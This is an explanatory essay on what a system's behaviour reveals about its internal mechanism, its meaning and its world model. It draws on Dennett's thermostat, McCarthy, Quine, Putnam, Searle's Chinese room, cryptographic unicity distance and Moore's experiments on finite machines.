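# What a limited system's behaviour shows about its internal model, and whether narrow AI systems know anything

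## The question, and three things "internal model" can mean

An internal model is whatever inside a system produces its behaviour or represents its surroundings. People who study animals, brains or computer programs often have to infer one from what the system does, which is unreliable because very different insides can produce the same behaviour. One line of thought holds that the inference becomes more reliable as the system becomes more capable. A device that does one small job could work in many ways, and its inner states could stand for many things, while a device that handles a wide range of tasks seems to leave fewer possibilities. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) developed a version of this idea in *True Believers*, starting from a thermostat. The idea bears on everyday talk about machines, since people readily say that a thermostat, a Go program or a program that predicts protein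 shapes "knows" something, and it is not obvious what would make them right.

### One box, three questions

Take a box on a wall with one wire coming in and one going out. The incoming wire carries a number, and the outgoing wire switches a boiler on or off. An observer cannot open the box and does not know what the number measures. All the observer has is a behaviour record, meaning the finite list of inputs and outputs that the box has actually shown:

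| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in | 18 | 20 | 22 | 20 | 18 |
| Boiler | on | on | off | off | on |

The number 20 goes with "on" at step 2 and "off" at step 4, so the current number alone does not determine the output. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), described the same problem with a pendulum in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. A 40-centimetre pendulum that starts from 30 degrees is at 10 degrees a quarter of a second later, and 24 degrees out on the far side after another quarter-second. If it starts from rest at 10 degrees, however, it has only reached 3 degrees a quarter of a second later. Predicting the next position therefore requires the angular velocity as well as the current position. Ashby concluded that a "system" is a list of variables that the investigator picks, because any real object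 has infinitely many.

For the box, the missing variable has to do with the past. The box probably switches the boiler on below 19 and off above 21, and otherwise leaves it alone. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, by the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), describes a simple thermostat that works this way, with a two-degree band in which nothing changes. If the wire is the only input and the box does not act at random, the observer can already infer that the box has at least two possible internal states when a 20 arrives.

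"Internal model" can mean the box's mechanism, the states and steps by which it turns inputs into outputs. A relay could produce all five steps, using an electromagnet that pulls a contact open at one current and lets it spring shut at a lower one. So could a chip that stores two thresholds and the last output, or a clockwork timer that runs through the pattern on, on, off, off, on whatever the input. The observer can identify the timer by sending in 22 repeatedly, since the timer will carry on with its pattern while the relay and the chip keep the boiler off. But if the relay and the chip give the same output for every possible sequence of inputs, they are behaviourally equivalent, and no test through the wires will tell them apart.

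A different question is what the box's states are about. An interpretation answers this by assigning things in the world to a system's inner states. Dennett calls this a "model", a usage from formal logic, which is one reason the phrase "internal model" is confusing. If the number comes from a thermometer, McCarthy would read the states as "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK". But Dennett points out that the same control unit, with other attachments, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its states would then be about water or speed, even though nothing inside it had changed.

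Then there is the question of how much of the environment's structure someone could read off the box's behaviour. A world model is information from which one could predict the consequences of actions in an environment. For a heated house it would cover how fast the rooms cool with the boiler off, how long the boiler takes to warm them, and what an open window does. The box's rule contains two thresholds and none of this. The same rule would serve in a draughty barn and in a well-insulated flat. (Someone who assumed that the box does its job well might infer one thing more, namely that firing the boiler pushes the number up. That inference leans on an assumption about the box's purpose as well as on its behaviour.)

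Someone can answer one of these questions without being able to answer the others. An engineer with the full circuit diagram knows the mechanism but cannot tell from the diagram whether the states concern warmth, water or speed. A householder who knows that the box connects a thermometer in the hall to the boiler in the cellar knows as well as anyone what its states are about, but may not know whether it holds a relay or a chip. McCarthy noticed that the beliefs one would ascribe to thermostats vary less across possible designs than the machinery for measuring and representing temperature does. An observer who has worked out the switching rule can establish that nobody will recover a rate of cooling from it, without knowing what the box contains or what the number measures.

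A more complex box could reverse that last case. Suppose it adjusts thousands of stored numbers over a winter and starts firing the boiler an hour before the family gets up, earlier on frosty nights. The engineer can read every number and trace every step, and everyone agrees that the box's states concern the heating of this house. It could still be unclear whether the box's behaviour carries enough information to predict how the temperature would fall if the boiler broke down.

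### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Evidence underdetermines a question when it fits more than one hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples and oranges, when apples cost $1 and oranges cost $2. Six oranges would cost too much, but one orange and eight apples would cost exactly $10, as would two and six, three and four, or four and two. The bag has definite contents, and looking inside would show what they are.

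The same entry distinguishes evidence that is insufficient now from evidence that would be insufficient however much anyone collected. The evidence about the timer and the relay is of the first kind, because a longer record will tell them apart. The evidence about the relay and the chip is of the second kind as long as the observer examines only the wires, but opening the device would show which one it contains.

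Evidence can also fall short because a prediction rests on several assumptions, so its failure does not show which one to drop. For example, when the upstairs of McCarthy's house grew too hot, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly "believed" that the rooms were cold or the furnace thermostat mistakenly "believed" that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was wrong; the valve had stuck when a controller tried to shut off the flow of water.

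This does not mean that evidence can never decide between rival explanations. In *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, Norton (2003) argues that the sweeping version of the underdetermination thesis, that all evidence necessarily underdetermines any scientific theory, is little more than speculation and relies on too poor an account of induction. We have to work out case by case whether a particular record settles a particular question.

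Indeterminacy is the stronger claim that no fact settles which hypothesis is right. The standard example comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains it in detail. A translator meets someone who speaks a language the translator does not know at all. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator writes down "rabbit", tries the word on other occasions, and finds that the speaker agrees to it when a rabbit is there and rejects it when an owl is. But whenever a rabbit is there, so is an undetached part of a rabbit, so "undetached rabbit-part" fits these responses equally well. The translator could point at the ear and then the foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but this does not obviously help. The words the translator takes to mean "is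 the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", in which case a yes would still fit both translations.

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that this is only underdetermination. Theories about tables and trees also go beyond the data, and nobody concludes that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that translation has a further problem, because rival translations remain even after we choose one total theory of nature and let it fix all the physical facts. He held that there are no facts beyond what the physical facts settle, so he concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct.

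A simple case of the puzzle is whether the box's states are about the temperature of the room or the current on the wire, which rises and falls with the temperature. Someone who thinks this is indeterminate would say that a complete description of the box, the wire, the boiler and the house is compatible with both answers. But that description would clearly settle whether the box contains a relay.

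Philosophers disagree about how far indeterminacy reaches. Dennett allows that two rival accounts of a person's beliefs may do about equally well, with no fact about which one is true, but he thinks radically different rivals are a negligible worry in practice for human beings. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Lewis expected some mild indeterminacy to remain but saw no convincing example of the radical kind. Nick Bostrom argues in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* that indeterminacy comes in degrees, in an interesting sense, and that the degree is probably not very high.

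### Narrow and general systems

A narrow system is competent at one task, or a few related tasks, in a restricted range of situations. A general system is competent across many tasks and situations, including new ones. The difference is a matter of degree and depends on the number of tasks, the variety of situations, how far ahead the system plans, and how it responds to unfamiliar situations.

A system can be broad in one of these respects and narrow in another. A chess program has a single task, but it encounters an enormous variety of positions and looks many moves ahead. If the rules for how the knight moves changed, a program with the old rules built in would keep following them. A household controller that runs the heating, lights, blinds and locks from a fixed timetable has more tasks but does no planning.

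McCarthy's heating system shows the last scale on its own. It could not detect that the valve had failed to close. The family worked around the fault by turning everything off until the whole house had cooled, then letting both floors warm up together. The system was physically able to do the same. A more advanced system, he suggests, would check whether its actions had succeeded, report failures and adapt to them. These abilities would widen the system considerably without giving it a second task.

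He also noted that the AI programs of his day worked in limited domains, such as one particular game or sentences about one subject. He thought general intelligence would require general models of situations that change over time and of actors with goals and strategies, along with knowledge of how to obtain information. This claim about what a general system must contain is close to what can be called the narrowing thesis, which says that the wider a system's competence, the fewer internal models fit it. The thesis can mean three different things, one for each sense of "internal model".

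- For mechanisms: the wider the range of tasks and situations a system handles well, the fewer mechanisms could be producing its behaviour.
- For interpretations: the wider that range, the fewer assignments of things in the world to its inner states will fit.
- For world models: the wider that range, the more of the environment's structure someone could recover from what the system does.

Each of these needs its own argument. Dennett's argument concerns interpretation. He adds senses and abilities to a thermostat until few interpretations of its states still fit. In the same essay, though, he stresses that many mechanisms can fill one role. There are, he writes, indefinitely many ways of being a spark plug or of ordering 500 shares of General Motors. He also separates two empirical claims. The first is that human behaviour follows the patterns that talk of beliefs and desires picks out, which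 he regards as confirmed beyond reasonable doubt. The second is that something in the brain has a roughly matching structure, which he thinks likely in some version but far from assured. A reader could accept the first and reject the second. An argument about world models would need different premises, including one about how good the system's choices are, and might assume nothing about its internal mechanism.

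### Saying that a machine believes something

McCarthy considers it legitimate to ascribe knowledge, beliefs or wants to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considers it useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict or explain its behaviour, or repair or improve it.

Ascribing beliefs to a system can be legitimate without being very useful, and his example is the thermostat. He ascribes to it the three beliefs about the room and one goal, that the room should be OK, but no opinion about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on. He calls this ascription legitimate, partly as a provocation, and admits that it does little for anyone who already understands thermostats. If someone cut the wires to the furnace, he would still want to say that the thermostat knows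 whether the room is too cold, because saying so might help with the repair. He doesn't think complexity decides whether a system can be said to have beliefs, since cars are more complex than thermostats and it is hard to ascribe beliefs to a car.

According to McCarthy, ascribing mental qualities to a machine is most straightforward when people know the machine's structure, and most useful when they know very little about it. It can still be useful when they have a complete program listing, because the program's current state may be hard to observe, and a full simulation of the program and its environment might run a billion times too slowly to help.

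Dennett approaches the same practice through prediction, and distinguishes three strategies that he calls stances. We take the physical stance when we predict what a thing will do from its material make-up and the laws of physics. We take the design stance when we assume that it will work as its designer intended. Almost anyone can predict this way when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but if the clock is filled with liquid helium, only the physical stance is useful. We take the intentional stance when we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. For the box on the wall, the physical stance means calculating the current in the relay, the design stance means reading the setting on the dial, and the intentional stance means saying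 that the box wants the room at 20 degrees and believes that it is colder.

Whether successful prediction from the intentional stance is enough for real belief depends on one's theory of belief. The stance can also predict correctly without adding any predictive power. Dennett imagines a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but everyone knew that already. McCarthy treats stones similarly. He prefers the simplest ascription of beliefs that still accounts for the behaviour, which for a stone is no beliefs at all.

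## Dennett's thermostat: why richer connections leave fewer interpretations

According to Dennett, a true believer is any system whose behaviour people can predict reliably, and in great variety, from the intentional stance. He admits that this test looks shallow, because it does not mention what is inside the system. But he thinks a versatile system could pass it only if its insides met severe conditions, and he argues for this by imagining a thermostat that is improved bit by bit.

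### From a simple thermostat to a rich one

Dennett starts, half in jest, by granting the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires. Some of the beliefs are about the room (too cold, too hot), some are about the boiler (on, off), and one is that firing the boiler is the way to make the room warmer. This is more generous than McCarthy, who gave the thermostat no belief about whether the heat is on. Dennett then takes most of it back, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and words like "warm" credit it with too much. He replaces them with letters, so the thermostat now believes only that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F it should do K. He calls F and G "dummy predicates", which hold a place in the pattern but have no meaning of their own yet.

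Replacing the words with letters shows why the same control unit could also serve a water tank or a train. In a house, A is the room, F is "warm" and K is firing the boiler. On a water tank, A is the tank, F is "full" and K is opening the inlet. On a train, F could be "fast" and K could be opening the throttle. Dennett argues that one sensor and one boiler provide too few connections to the world to give the states much meaning.

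So Dennett gives the thermostat more connections to the world. It gets an eye that can tell when the people in the room are huddled and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. It has some facts about geography, so if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. It also chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest and most reliable dealer, and checks the weather stripping.

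Suppose someone now moves this unit from the wall to a water tank. There are no shivering people there, the date in Winnipeg doesn't indicate the water level, and buying heating oil doesn't fill the tank. The state that had one cause and one effect in the original thermostat can now follow from a thermometer reading, a complaint or the sight of guests huddled on a sofa, and it can lead to a fuel order or a search for draughts. No one could read that state as "the tank is too empty" and still make sense of all these causes and effects together.

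The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A simple thermostat's control unit fixes only how a few states hang together (when the A is not F enough, do K).
2. Many things in the world fit that pattern, so the same unit would work in a room, on a tank or on a train.
3. What its states are about therefore depends on what someone has attached it to, and a new attachment changes it completely.
4. Extra senses, information and actions give each state more links to the world and to the other states.
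5. Every extra link is a further condition that an interpretation has to meet, so fewer interpretations meet all of them.
6. With enough links, nobody can imagine another setting in which the device would work, and only one interpretation remains in practice.
7. At that point we say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

Dennett's wording of step 6 is that "a unique semantic interpretation is practically (but never in principle) dictated". When he says the class of satisfactory "models" gets smaller, he means that fewer interpretations make the system's formulas true, not that fewer mechanisms could be inside it.

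Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, retells an example from Dennett's earlier work about a woman called Mary and two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's internal processes copy Mary's as closely as you like. Sally's program gives the same outputs as Ruth's for the same inputs but uses a quite different computational strategy, so Sally's delays and errors may not match Mary's. Someone who ascribes Mary's beliefs and desires to all three will predict their actions equally well. Mary's links to the world are as rich as anybody's, so if Sally is possible, a system's links to the world can be rich enough to leave one reasonable interpretation of its states and still leave open how it works.

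This is consistent with Dennett's remark about severe conditions on the inside, because a system can need a lot of machinery without needing one particular kind. He says that a general-purpose eye, unlike a detector of shivering objects, would need a vastly more complicated inner structure, and he mentions combinatorial explosion, in which a small gain in ability multiplies the complexity of the design. He also warns that understanding the insides of a simple system gives very little basis for understanding those of a complex one.

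### Which links count

Step 5 is the weak point in the list. Suppose we improve the thermostat by adding a second thermometer next to the first. It now has twice as many senses, but someone could still move it to the tank by fitting two level gauges, so the extra sense rules out no interpretations. The ear and the fuel orders rule out far more. Counting links therefore can't be the right way to measure how rich a system is.

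A new ability usually brings new internal states, and these need interpreting too. A thermostat that buys fuel has states for prices and for dealers, and at first these are dummy predicates like the rest.

Dennett refers to the computer scientist Patrick Hayes for the formal version of his claim. In the "Naive Physics Manifesto" of the late 1970s, Hayes proposed that researchers write down in logic what ordinary people know about the physical world, including how liquids behave and what holds things up. One of his requirements was density, a high ratio of facts to concepts, because he thought that a theory with few facts for its concepts would not determine what its symbols meant.

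For example, a theory might have one relation, R, and two axioms: nothing bears R to itself, and if x bears R to y and y bears R to z, then x bears R to z. Its author meant R to be "is above", but "is heavier than", "is older than" and "is an ancestor of" also satisfy the axioms, so they are unintended models. A third axiom might say that liquid runs from x to y if x bears R to y and a pipe joins them. This rules out "is an ancestor of" as long as "liquid" and "pipe" have their normal meanings. But if those are also uninterpreted symbols, the axiom adds two more terms to interpret as well as one new fact.

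McCarthy was sympathetic to Hayes's project but doubted that density was the right measure. In notes on the paper in 1978, he suggested that the ratio of facts to concepts ought to be above two, so that the average concept does somewhat more than connect two others, but immediately added that this was not a precise idea. Nobody has a well-defined way to count facts. "The cup is on the table and the table is on the floor" could be one fact or two, and an author could add a third by rephrasing the first. Storing a hundred rewordings of the same fact would not make a thermostat any harder to move to the tank.

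### The codebreaker's version

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy compares finding out what a machine believes to solving a cryptogram, a better comparison that Dennett borrows in a footnote. The codebreaker guesses the type of cipher and the translation of parts of the text, and stops when the guesses turn the whole text into a plausible message. Nobody proves that the solution is unique, but people almost never find two different solutions unless the cryptogram is very short.

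A coded message can be too short to have only one sensible reading. In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, introduced the unicity distance, which is roughly the length at which we should expect only one. The standard example is the simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another one throughout the message.

A key for this cipher is a reordering of the 26 letters, so there are 26! keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Picking out one key takes log₂(26!) ≈ 88.4 bits of information, or about 88 yes-or-no answers. A letter would carry log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits if all letters were equally likely and independent, but English text is predictable (a "u" usually follows a "q"), so each letter carries only about 1.5 bits. The difference, about 3.2 bits a letter, is the redundancy that helps the codebreaker.

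Of all the possible strings of N letters, only a share of about 2^(−3.2N) reads as English. If we treat what a wrong key produces as a random string, the expected number of wrong keys that nonetheless give a sensible message is about

2^(88.4 − 3.2N).

With 10 letters of coded text, this comes to about 10¹⁷ wrong keys. A codebreaker with 20 letters has eliminated nearly every key, but about 22 million wrong ones still work. The expected number of wrong keys falls to one at 88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 27.6 letters and to less than one ten-millionth at 35, so 15 more letters are almost certain to rule out the millions that remained at 20.

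Pommerening, in *Theoretical Security*, says that the figure of 27.6 fits experience with real cryptograms well, but he notes that the derivation treats all meaningful texts of a given length as equally probable, which is clearly false for short ones. The formula does badly on the simplest cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places, giving a unicity distance of 1.5 letters where his example had suggested about 5.

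The classical estimate can also be too high. Lin's *Revisiting Unicity Distance* (2024) treated passages from six English novels as the complete set of possible messages and checked every candidate. More than 99% of the passages were uniquely identifiable at 18 letters, ten fewer than the classical estimate. Limiting the messages to six known books makes the codebreaker's job easier, but models based on public tables of English letter sequences also predicted the results much better than the classical formula did, so the formula itself is a rough guide.

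Lin's analysis also shows that a substitution cipher changes the names of the letters but not which positions hold the same letter. The pattern that remains is very close to Dennett's dummy predicates. EYE and DID have the same pattern, and TOO has a different one. A codebreaker looking at three different symbols can't tell CAT from DOG, because the symbols show only the pattern. In the same way, someone looking at the control unit alone sees only that one state leads to another.

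An interpretation of the thermostat is like a key, the links among its states are like the coded text, and regularities in the world are like redundancy in the message. If messages were random strings of letters, they would have no redundancy, and no amount of coded text would help identify the key. The thermostat's eye and ear help narrow the interpretations because shivering, complaints, low thermometer readings and December in Winnipeg tend to occur together, and nothing about water tanks follows the same pattern.

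The comparison also shows when step 5 will fail. A substitution cipher has one key, which stays the same size as the text grows. In a one-time pad, the sender uses a fresh random key letter for each letter of the message, so the key grows as fast as the text and the unicity distance is infinite. A thermostat that gained one new unconnected state with each new sensor would be like a one-time pad. Dennett's thermostat avoids this because its new states feed into the old ones and serve as premises for them. A fuel order depends on the price, but also on whether the room is cold. It's plausible that the number of links in such a system grows faster than the number of states, but this is an extra assumption, because adding abilities does not guarantee it.

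A codebreaker can read the whole message without recovering the whole key. The message ATTACKATDAWN uses only seven letters, and Lin calculates that just 31.6 of the key's 88.4 bits affect what the codebreaker sees. Even with both the message and its coded version, the codebreaker would not know what happens to Z. Similarly, if the thermostat has a state for floods and no flood ever comes, we may be unable to tell from its behaviour what that state means, however well the rest of the interpretation fits.

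The comparison breaks down in an important way because the codebreaker knows English. That knowledge lets her recognise a sensible message, and it is the source of the 3.2 bits. An observer of a strange machine has no such knowledge of which interpretations are sensible. In its place, McCarthy offers criteria for ascribing beliefs well. The beliefs should include fairly obvious consequences of one another, change in a reasonable way, be as consistent as possible, and make the system's actions look somewhat rational given its goals. The system should also believe what it asserts, unless we have a reason to say that it is lying.

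He accepts that these criteria are vague but doubts that radically different ascriptions would work equally well for any system of practical interest. If they did, he argues, we would notice ambiguities about our own acquaintances that nothing could resolve. This is decent evidence about people but weaker evidence about machines, because we share a language and most of our interests with our acquaintances, which helps us interpret them.

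Ascribing beliefs also differs from solving a cryptogram in that there might be no original message to find. Somebody wrote the cryptogram, so it had one message all along, even if the text is too short to identify it. McCarthy allows for this difference by saying that a system believes something in a given state if all the reasonably good ascriptions agree that it does. We can then ascribe beliefs without first finding a single best interpretation, and if better evidence rules out some of the rivals, the remaining ones may agree about more.

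### Putnam's reshuffle

Dennett's "never in principle" could be a small concession or a very large one. An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam would make it very large. Putnam was arguing against metaphysical realism, roughly the view that the world is a certain way independently of how we think about it. In the example from PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument*, the word "cat" turns out to apply to cats*, which might just be cherries. Putnam didn't believe this about "cat", but he thought the realist would have to accept it, and he took that as a reason to reject realism. *New Philosophy for a New Millennium* discusses the version in his *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), which is called the permutation argument.

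A house with three rooms is enough to show how it works. An advanced thermostat has a name for each room (C, H and T), a predicate for being cold, and a relation for being above. The cellar is the only cold room. Now move every room along one place, so that the cellar goes to the hall, the hall to the attic and the attic to the cellar, and change the meaning of every symbol to match:

| Symbol | Ordinary interpretation | Reshuffled interpretation |
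|---|---|---|
| C | the cellar | the hall |
| H | the hall | the attic |
| T | the attic | the cellar |
| "is cold" | applies to the cellar | applies to the hall |
| "is above" | attic–hall, hall–cellar, attic–cellar | cellar–attic, attic–hall, cellar–hall |

"C is cold" was true because C named the cellar and "is cold" applied to the cellar. It is still true, because C now names the hall and "is cold" applies to the hall. "H is above C" was about the hall and the cellar. It is now about the attic and the hall, and it is still true. Every other sentence in this vocabulary also keeps its truth value.

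We can count how many interpretations extra information rules out. Suppose the three names stand for three different rooms. There are 6 ways to assign the names, 8 sets of rooms that "is cold" could apply to, and 512 relations that "is above" could stand for (one yes or no for each of the nine ordered pairs). That makes 24,576 interpretations. Each simple sentence we add, such as "C is cold" or "H is not above T", cuts the number in half. After twelve of them we have stated every simple fact, and 6 interpretations remain. No further sentence will remove any of the 6, because they differ only by a reshuffle of the rooms. Adding a new word doesn't help, because Putnam can reshuffle what it applies to as well.

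Dennett and Putnam are both right about something. Extra links cut the number of interpretations enormously, as step 5 says, but only up to a point. The philosopher Jody Azzouni notes that Putnam separates "theoretical" constraints on reference, which are sentences with fixed truth values, from "operational" ones, and argues that the theoretical ones can do little alone to fix what words refer to. The twelve sentences are theoretical constraints.

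The obvious reply is that C is about the cellar because the thermostat's sensor is there. Dennett's thermostat is a physical device with wires, which the list of sentences leaves out. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis allows causal links of this kind to help fix reference. For example, the description that introduces "beech tree" may require that beech trees be the causal source, in a certain way, of a speaker's uses of the term. Putnam answers moves like this by saying that he can reassign the reference of "causes" too. But this seems to miss the point of the reply, which is that the cellar affects the sensor whatever anybody's word "causes" refers to.

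Lewis also offered a more general answer, which is that some interpretations are better than others because they assign more natural properties to words. Being a tiger is more natural than being an animal that looks like a tiger from a distance, so "tiger" is more likely to mean the first, other things being equal. In the house, the reshuffled "is cold" applies to a room when the room before it in the cycle is cold. That is a much odder property than being cold. (Scholars disagree about whether Lewis held this view about words himself or was only offering it to a certain kind of opponent.)

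A critic can ask why meaning should favour natural properties at all, and the answer can look like a stipulation made to block Putnam's argument. If we accept that it does favour them, naturalness solves a different problem from the one that extra senses solve. Temperature, water level and speed are all perfectly natural quantities, so naturalness can't determine which of them a bare control unit is about. Richer links can rule out the tank and the train, but not the reshuffles. Naturalness might rule out the reshuffles, but it would do so for a simple thermostat as much as for a person, so it gives no advantage to more competent systems.

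Putnam's argument also doesn't refute step 6 in the sense Dennett cares about most. Dennett asks whether the device would work in some other place, and a reshuffled interpretation only redescribes the same device in the same house.

### Twin Earth and the actual boiler

Another of Putnam's thought experiments does supply a second place. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except that the liquid people call "water" is made of XYZ instead of H₂O. In the New Statesman's version, Sarah on Earth and Twin Sarah have the same psychological states. Putnam said they still mean different things by "water", since Sarah refers to H₂O and Twin Sarah refers to XYZ.

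If he is right, no amount of inner richness could settle what Sarah's word refers to, because Twin Sarah has the same richness. Dennett accepts this and says the same is true of thermostats. A thermostat's belief is about a particular boiler because the thermostat is connected to that boiler. He asks what other boiler you would want to say it was about. Likewise, your own belief that the boiler is on is about the one in your cellar, and not its twin on Twin Earth, because of your actual surroundings.

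Two identical enriched thermostats in two identical houses have exactly the same internal organisation, yet each has beliefs about its own room. In step 7, Dennett says the device has beliefs about "this very room". The links can explain why its beliefs are about rooms and heat, but which room they are about depends on where the device is.

Simple and rich systems differ in how much their surroundings could change without affecting them. A "Twin Earth" for a plain thermostat could have a water tank in place of the room. For you, it would have to match Earth in everything you can notice, or your state would change dramatically when you arrived. Dennett describes this constraint as working in both directions. If we hold a rich system in one state, it will operate properly only in a very specific environment. If we let its state vary and put it somewhere new, its senses will register the change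 and move it into a state that suits the new place.

We can also judge a system's richness better by asking which swaps it would fail to notice than by counting its senses or stored facts. A system can be extremely sensitive to one thing and blind to everything else. For example, a frog that snaps at any small dark moving thing will not notice if someone swaps its flies for pellets.

Dennett's essay omits another setting in which the enriched thermostat could work, a computer simulation of the house. An engineer could disconnect the device's camera, microphone and controls from the house and connect them to the simulation. If the simulation were good enough, the device would carry on as before, although there would be no room and no heat. Step 6 is therefore too strong if it means that the device would work nowhere else. But the engineer would have to simulate the shivering guests, the Canadian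 winters and the fuel dealers, all related to one another in the right way. A rich system can still work in more than one setting, but the settings have to share a lot of structure.

### Searle and the robot reply

The philosopher John Searle objected to the idea that a system has beliefs just because an interpretation fits it. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), he criticised McCarthy's claim that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs. Searle argued that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that a theory that can't tell them apart has failed.

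Searle's main argument is the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to match the symbols by shape and pass other symbols out. His answers look like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle says that a computer running a program is in the same position because it only manipulates symbols by their shape, so running a program can never be enough for understanding.

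One reply, which Searle called the robot reply, was that the room has too few connections to the world. On this view, the computer would understand if it were inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. Dennett improves the thermostat in the same way when he adds the eye, the ear and the errands.

Searle answered that anyone who makes this reply abandons the original claim, because they accept that manipulating symbols is not enough and that causal relations with the world have to be added. He also argued that adding them doesn't help. He imagined the man and his rule book inside the robot's head, where some of the symbols that reach the man come from the camera and some of those he hands out drive the motors in the robot's legs. The man doesn't know this. He follows the same kind of rules as before, and he understands neither the symbols nor what the robot is doing.

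Most of the answers deny that the man is the right place to look for understanding. According to the "systems reply", he is one part of a larger system, which understands Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle responded by having the man memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system is inside him. McCarthy still disagreed, comparing the man to Hyde and the process he carries out to Jekyll. Even if Hyde knows no Chinese, it doesn't follow that Jekyll knows none. Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle that running a program isn't enough, but thought that the robot reply survived. In his view, Searle had shown only that a causal link passing through a man with a rule book is the wrong kind of link, and other kinds might do better.

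Searle's argument is compatible with the claim that richer links leave fewer interpretations. An outside observer could establish that one symbol appears when a hamburger is in front of the robot's camera and that another appears just before the robot walks. With enough of these links, she could rule out nearly every rival reading of the symbols, but the man in the robot's head still wouldn't understand them. Searle denies that her success gives the robot any understanding of its own. Dennett thinks there is nothing more to look for. In *True Believers* he says that an inner feature could count as a representation only because of its role in regulating the behaviour of a system that the intentional stance predicts. Counting interpretations won't settle their disagreement, which is about whether meaning has to be available to the system itself.

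Dennett also says that there is "no magic moment" between a simple thermostat and a system with an internal representation of the world around it. The thermostat's representation is much less demanding than a robot's or a person's. This is in slight tension with step 7, where he reserves beliefs about heat for devices that fit one interpretation in practice, but he can reply that the beliefs become more specific by degrees and that "at that point" is loose wording.

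McCarthy would ascribe beliefs even more freely than Dennett. In his *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he complains that Dennett requires unnecessarily complete sets of beliefs and goals before ascribing any, perhaps because Dennett needs to convince behaviourists that the exercise is worthwhile. McCarthy suspects that we could sometimes ascribe beliefs without any goals. He compares calling a thermostat intentional to admitting 1 or 2 to the number system, and says that Dennett's stricter criteria would be like starting the numbers at 2 to persuade sceptics that numbers are useful. The comparison is good if thermostats and people belong to a single series, as 1 and 1,000 do, but Searle would deny that they do.

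## How many mechanisms fit a finite record

Dennett, McCarthy and Searle argued about what a system's states mean. How the system works is a different question. For a small enough device, we can count the mechanisms that fit what an observer has seen.

### Counting the rules

Take an alarm panel that connects four smoke detectors, one in each room, to a siren. Each detector is either on or off, so the panel can face 2⁴ = 16 situations. An input-output rule assigns "sound" or "stay silent" to each of them, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. Suppose an observer has seen ten of the situations:

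| Detectors on | Situations of this kind | Siren |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | silent |
| One | 4 | silent |
| Two | 6 | not yet seen |
| Three | 4 | sounds |
| Four | 1 | sounds |

The siren could sound or stay silent in each of the six unseen situations, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit the record. Under one, the siren sounds when at least two detectors are on, and under another, when at least three are. The other 62 treat some pairs of rooms differently from others. For example, the siren might sound for two detectors only if one of them is in the kitchen. Most people would bet on one of the first two rules, but that bet relies on what they know about alarm makers, because the ten observations fit all 64 rules equally well.

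Every new situation that the observer sees halves the number of possible rules, and after all 16 only one is left. Suppose that rule is "at least two detectors are on". The panel could follow it by storing 16 answers in a table and looking up the right one. It could also add up the detectors that are on and compare the total with two, or check the six pairs of rooms one after another. An engineer could then pass the result through two inverters, which flip the signal and flip it back, or through any larger even number of them, so infinitely many circuits follow the rule.

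Extra inverters are arguably padding and shouldn't count as a new mechanism, but the table and the adder differ in ways that matter to anyone repairing the panel. A wrong answer stored in the table causes mistakes in only one situation, while a fault in the adder could cause mistakes in many.

The number of situations doubles with every extra detector. An observer who sees one new situation a second would need 12 days to see them all for a panel with 20 detectors, and nearly 35,000 years for one with 40. This is a problem for the narrowing thesis about mechanisms. A system that copes with more situations gives an observer more to test, but the number of possible rules grows much faster than anyone can test them.

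### Adding memory

All of this assumed that the panel has no memory. If it has memory, seeing each of the 16 situations once is not enough, because the panel might respond differently the second time. Trial software, for example, behaves exactly like the full version for thirty days and stops working on day 31.

Suppose the siren can depend on the current situation and the one just before it. That gives 16 cases for the first step and 16 × 16 = 256 for later steps. The siren can be on or off in each of these 272 cases, so there are 2²⁷² possible rules, a number with 82 digits. If the siren can also depend on the situation two steps back, there are another 4,096 cases. No finite record shows how far back the panel's memory goes, so the number of possible rules has no upper limit.

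In "Gedanken-experiments on sequential machines" (1956), the mathematician Edward F. Moore studied what an experimenter can conclude about the inside of a finite machine from its inputs and outputs. He was the first to ask this question, according to *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996). His machines have a finite number of states. Each state shows an output, and the next state depends only on the present state and the input.

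Moore proved that for any finite experiment on such a machine, some other machine with different behaviour would have given the same result. For example, if the experimenter has tried a thousand inputs, the other machine could be a copy of the one she tested, with a counter added that makes it behave differently after the thousandth input.

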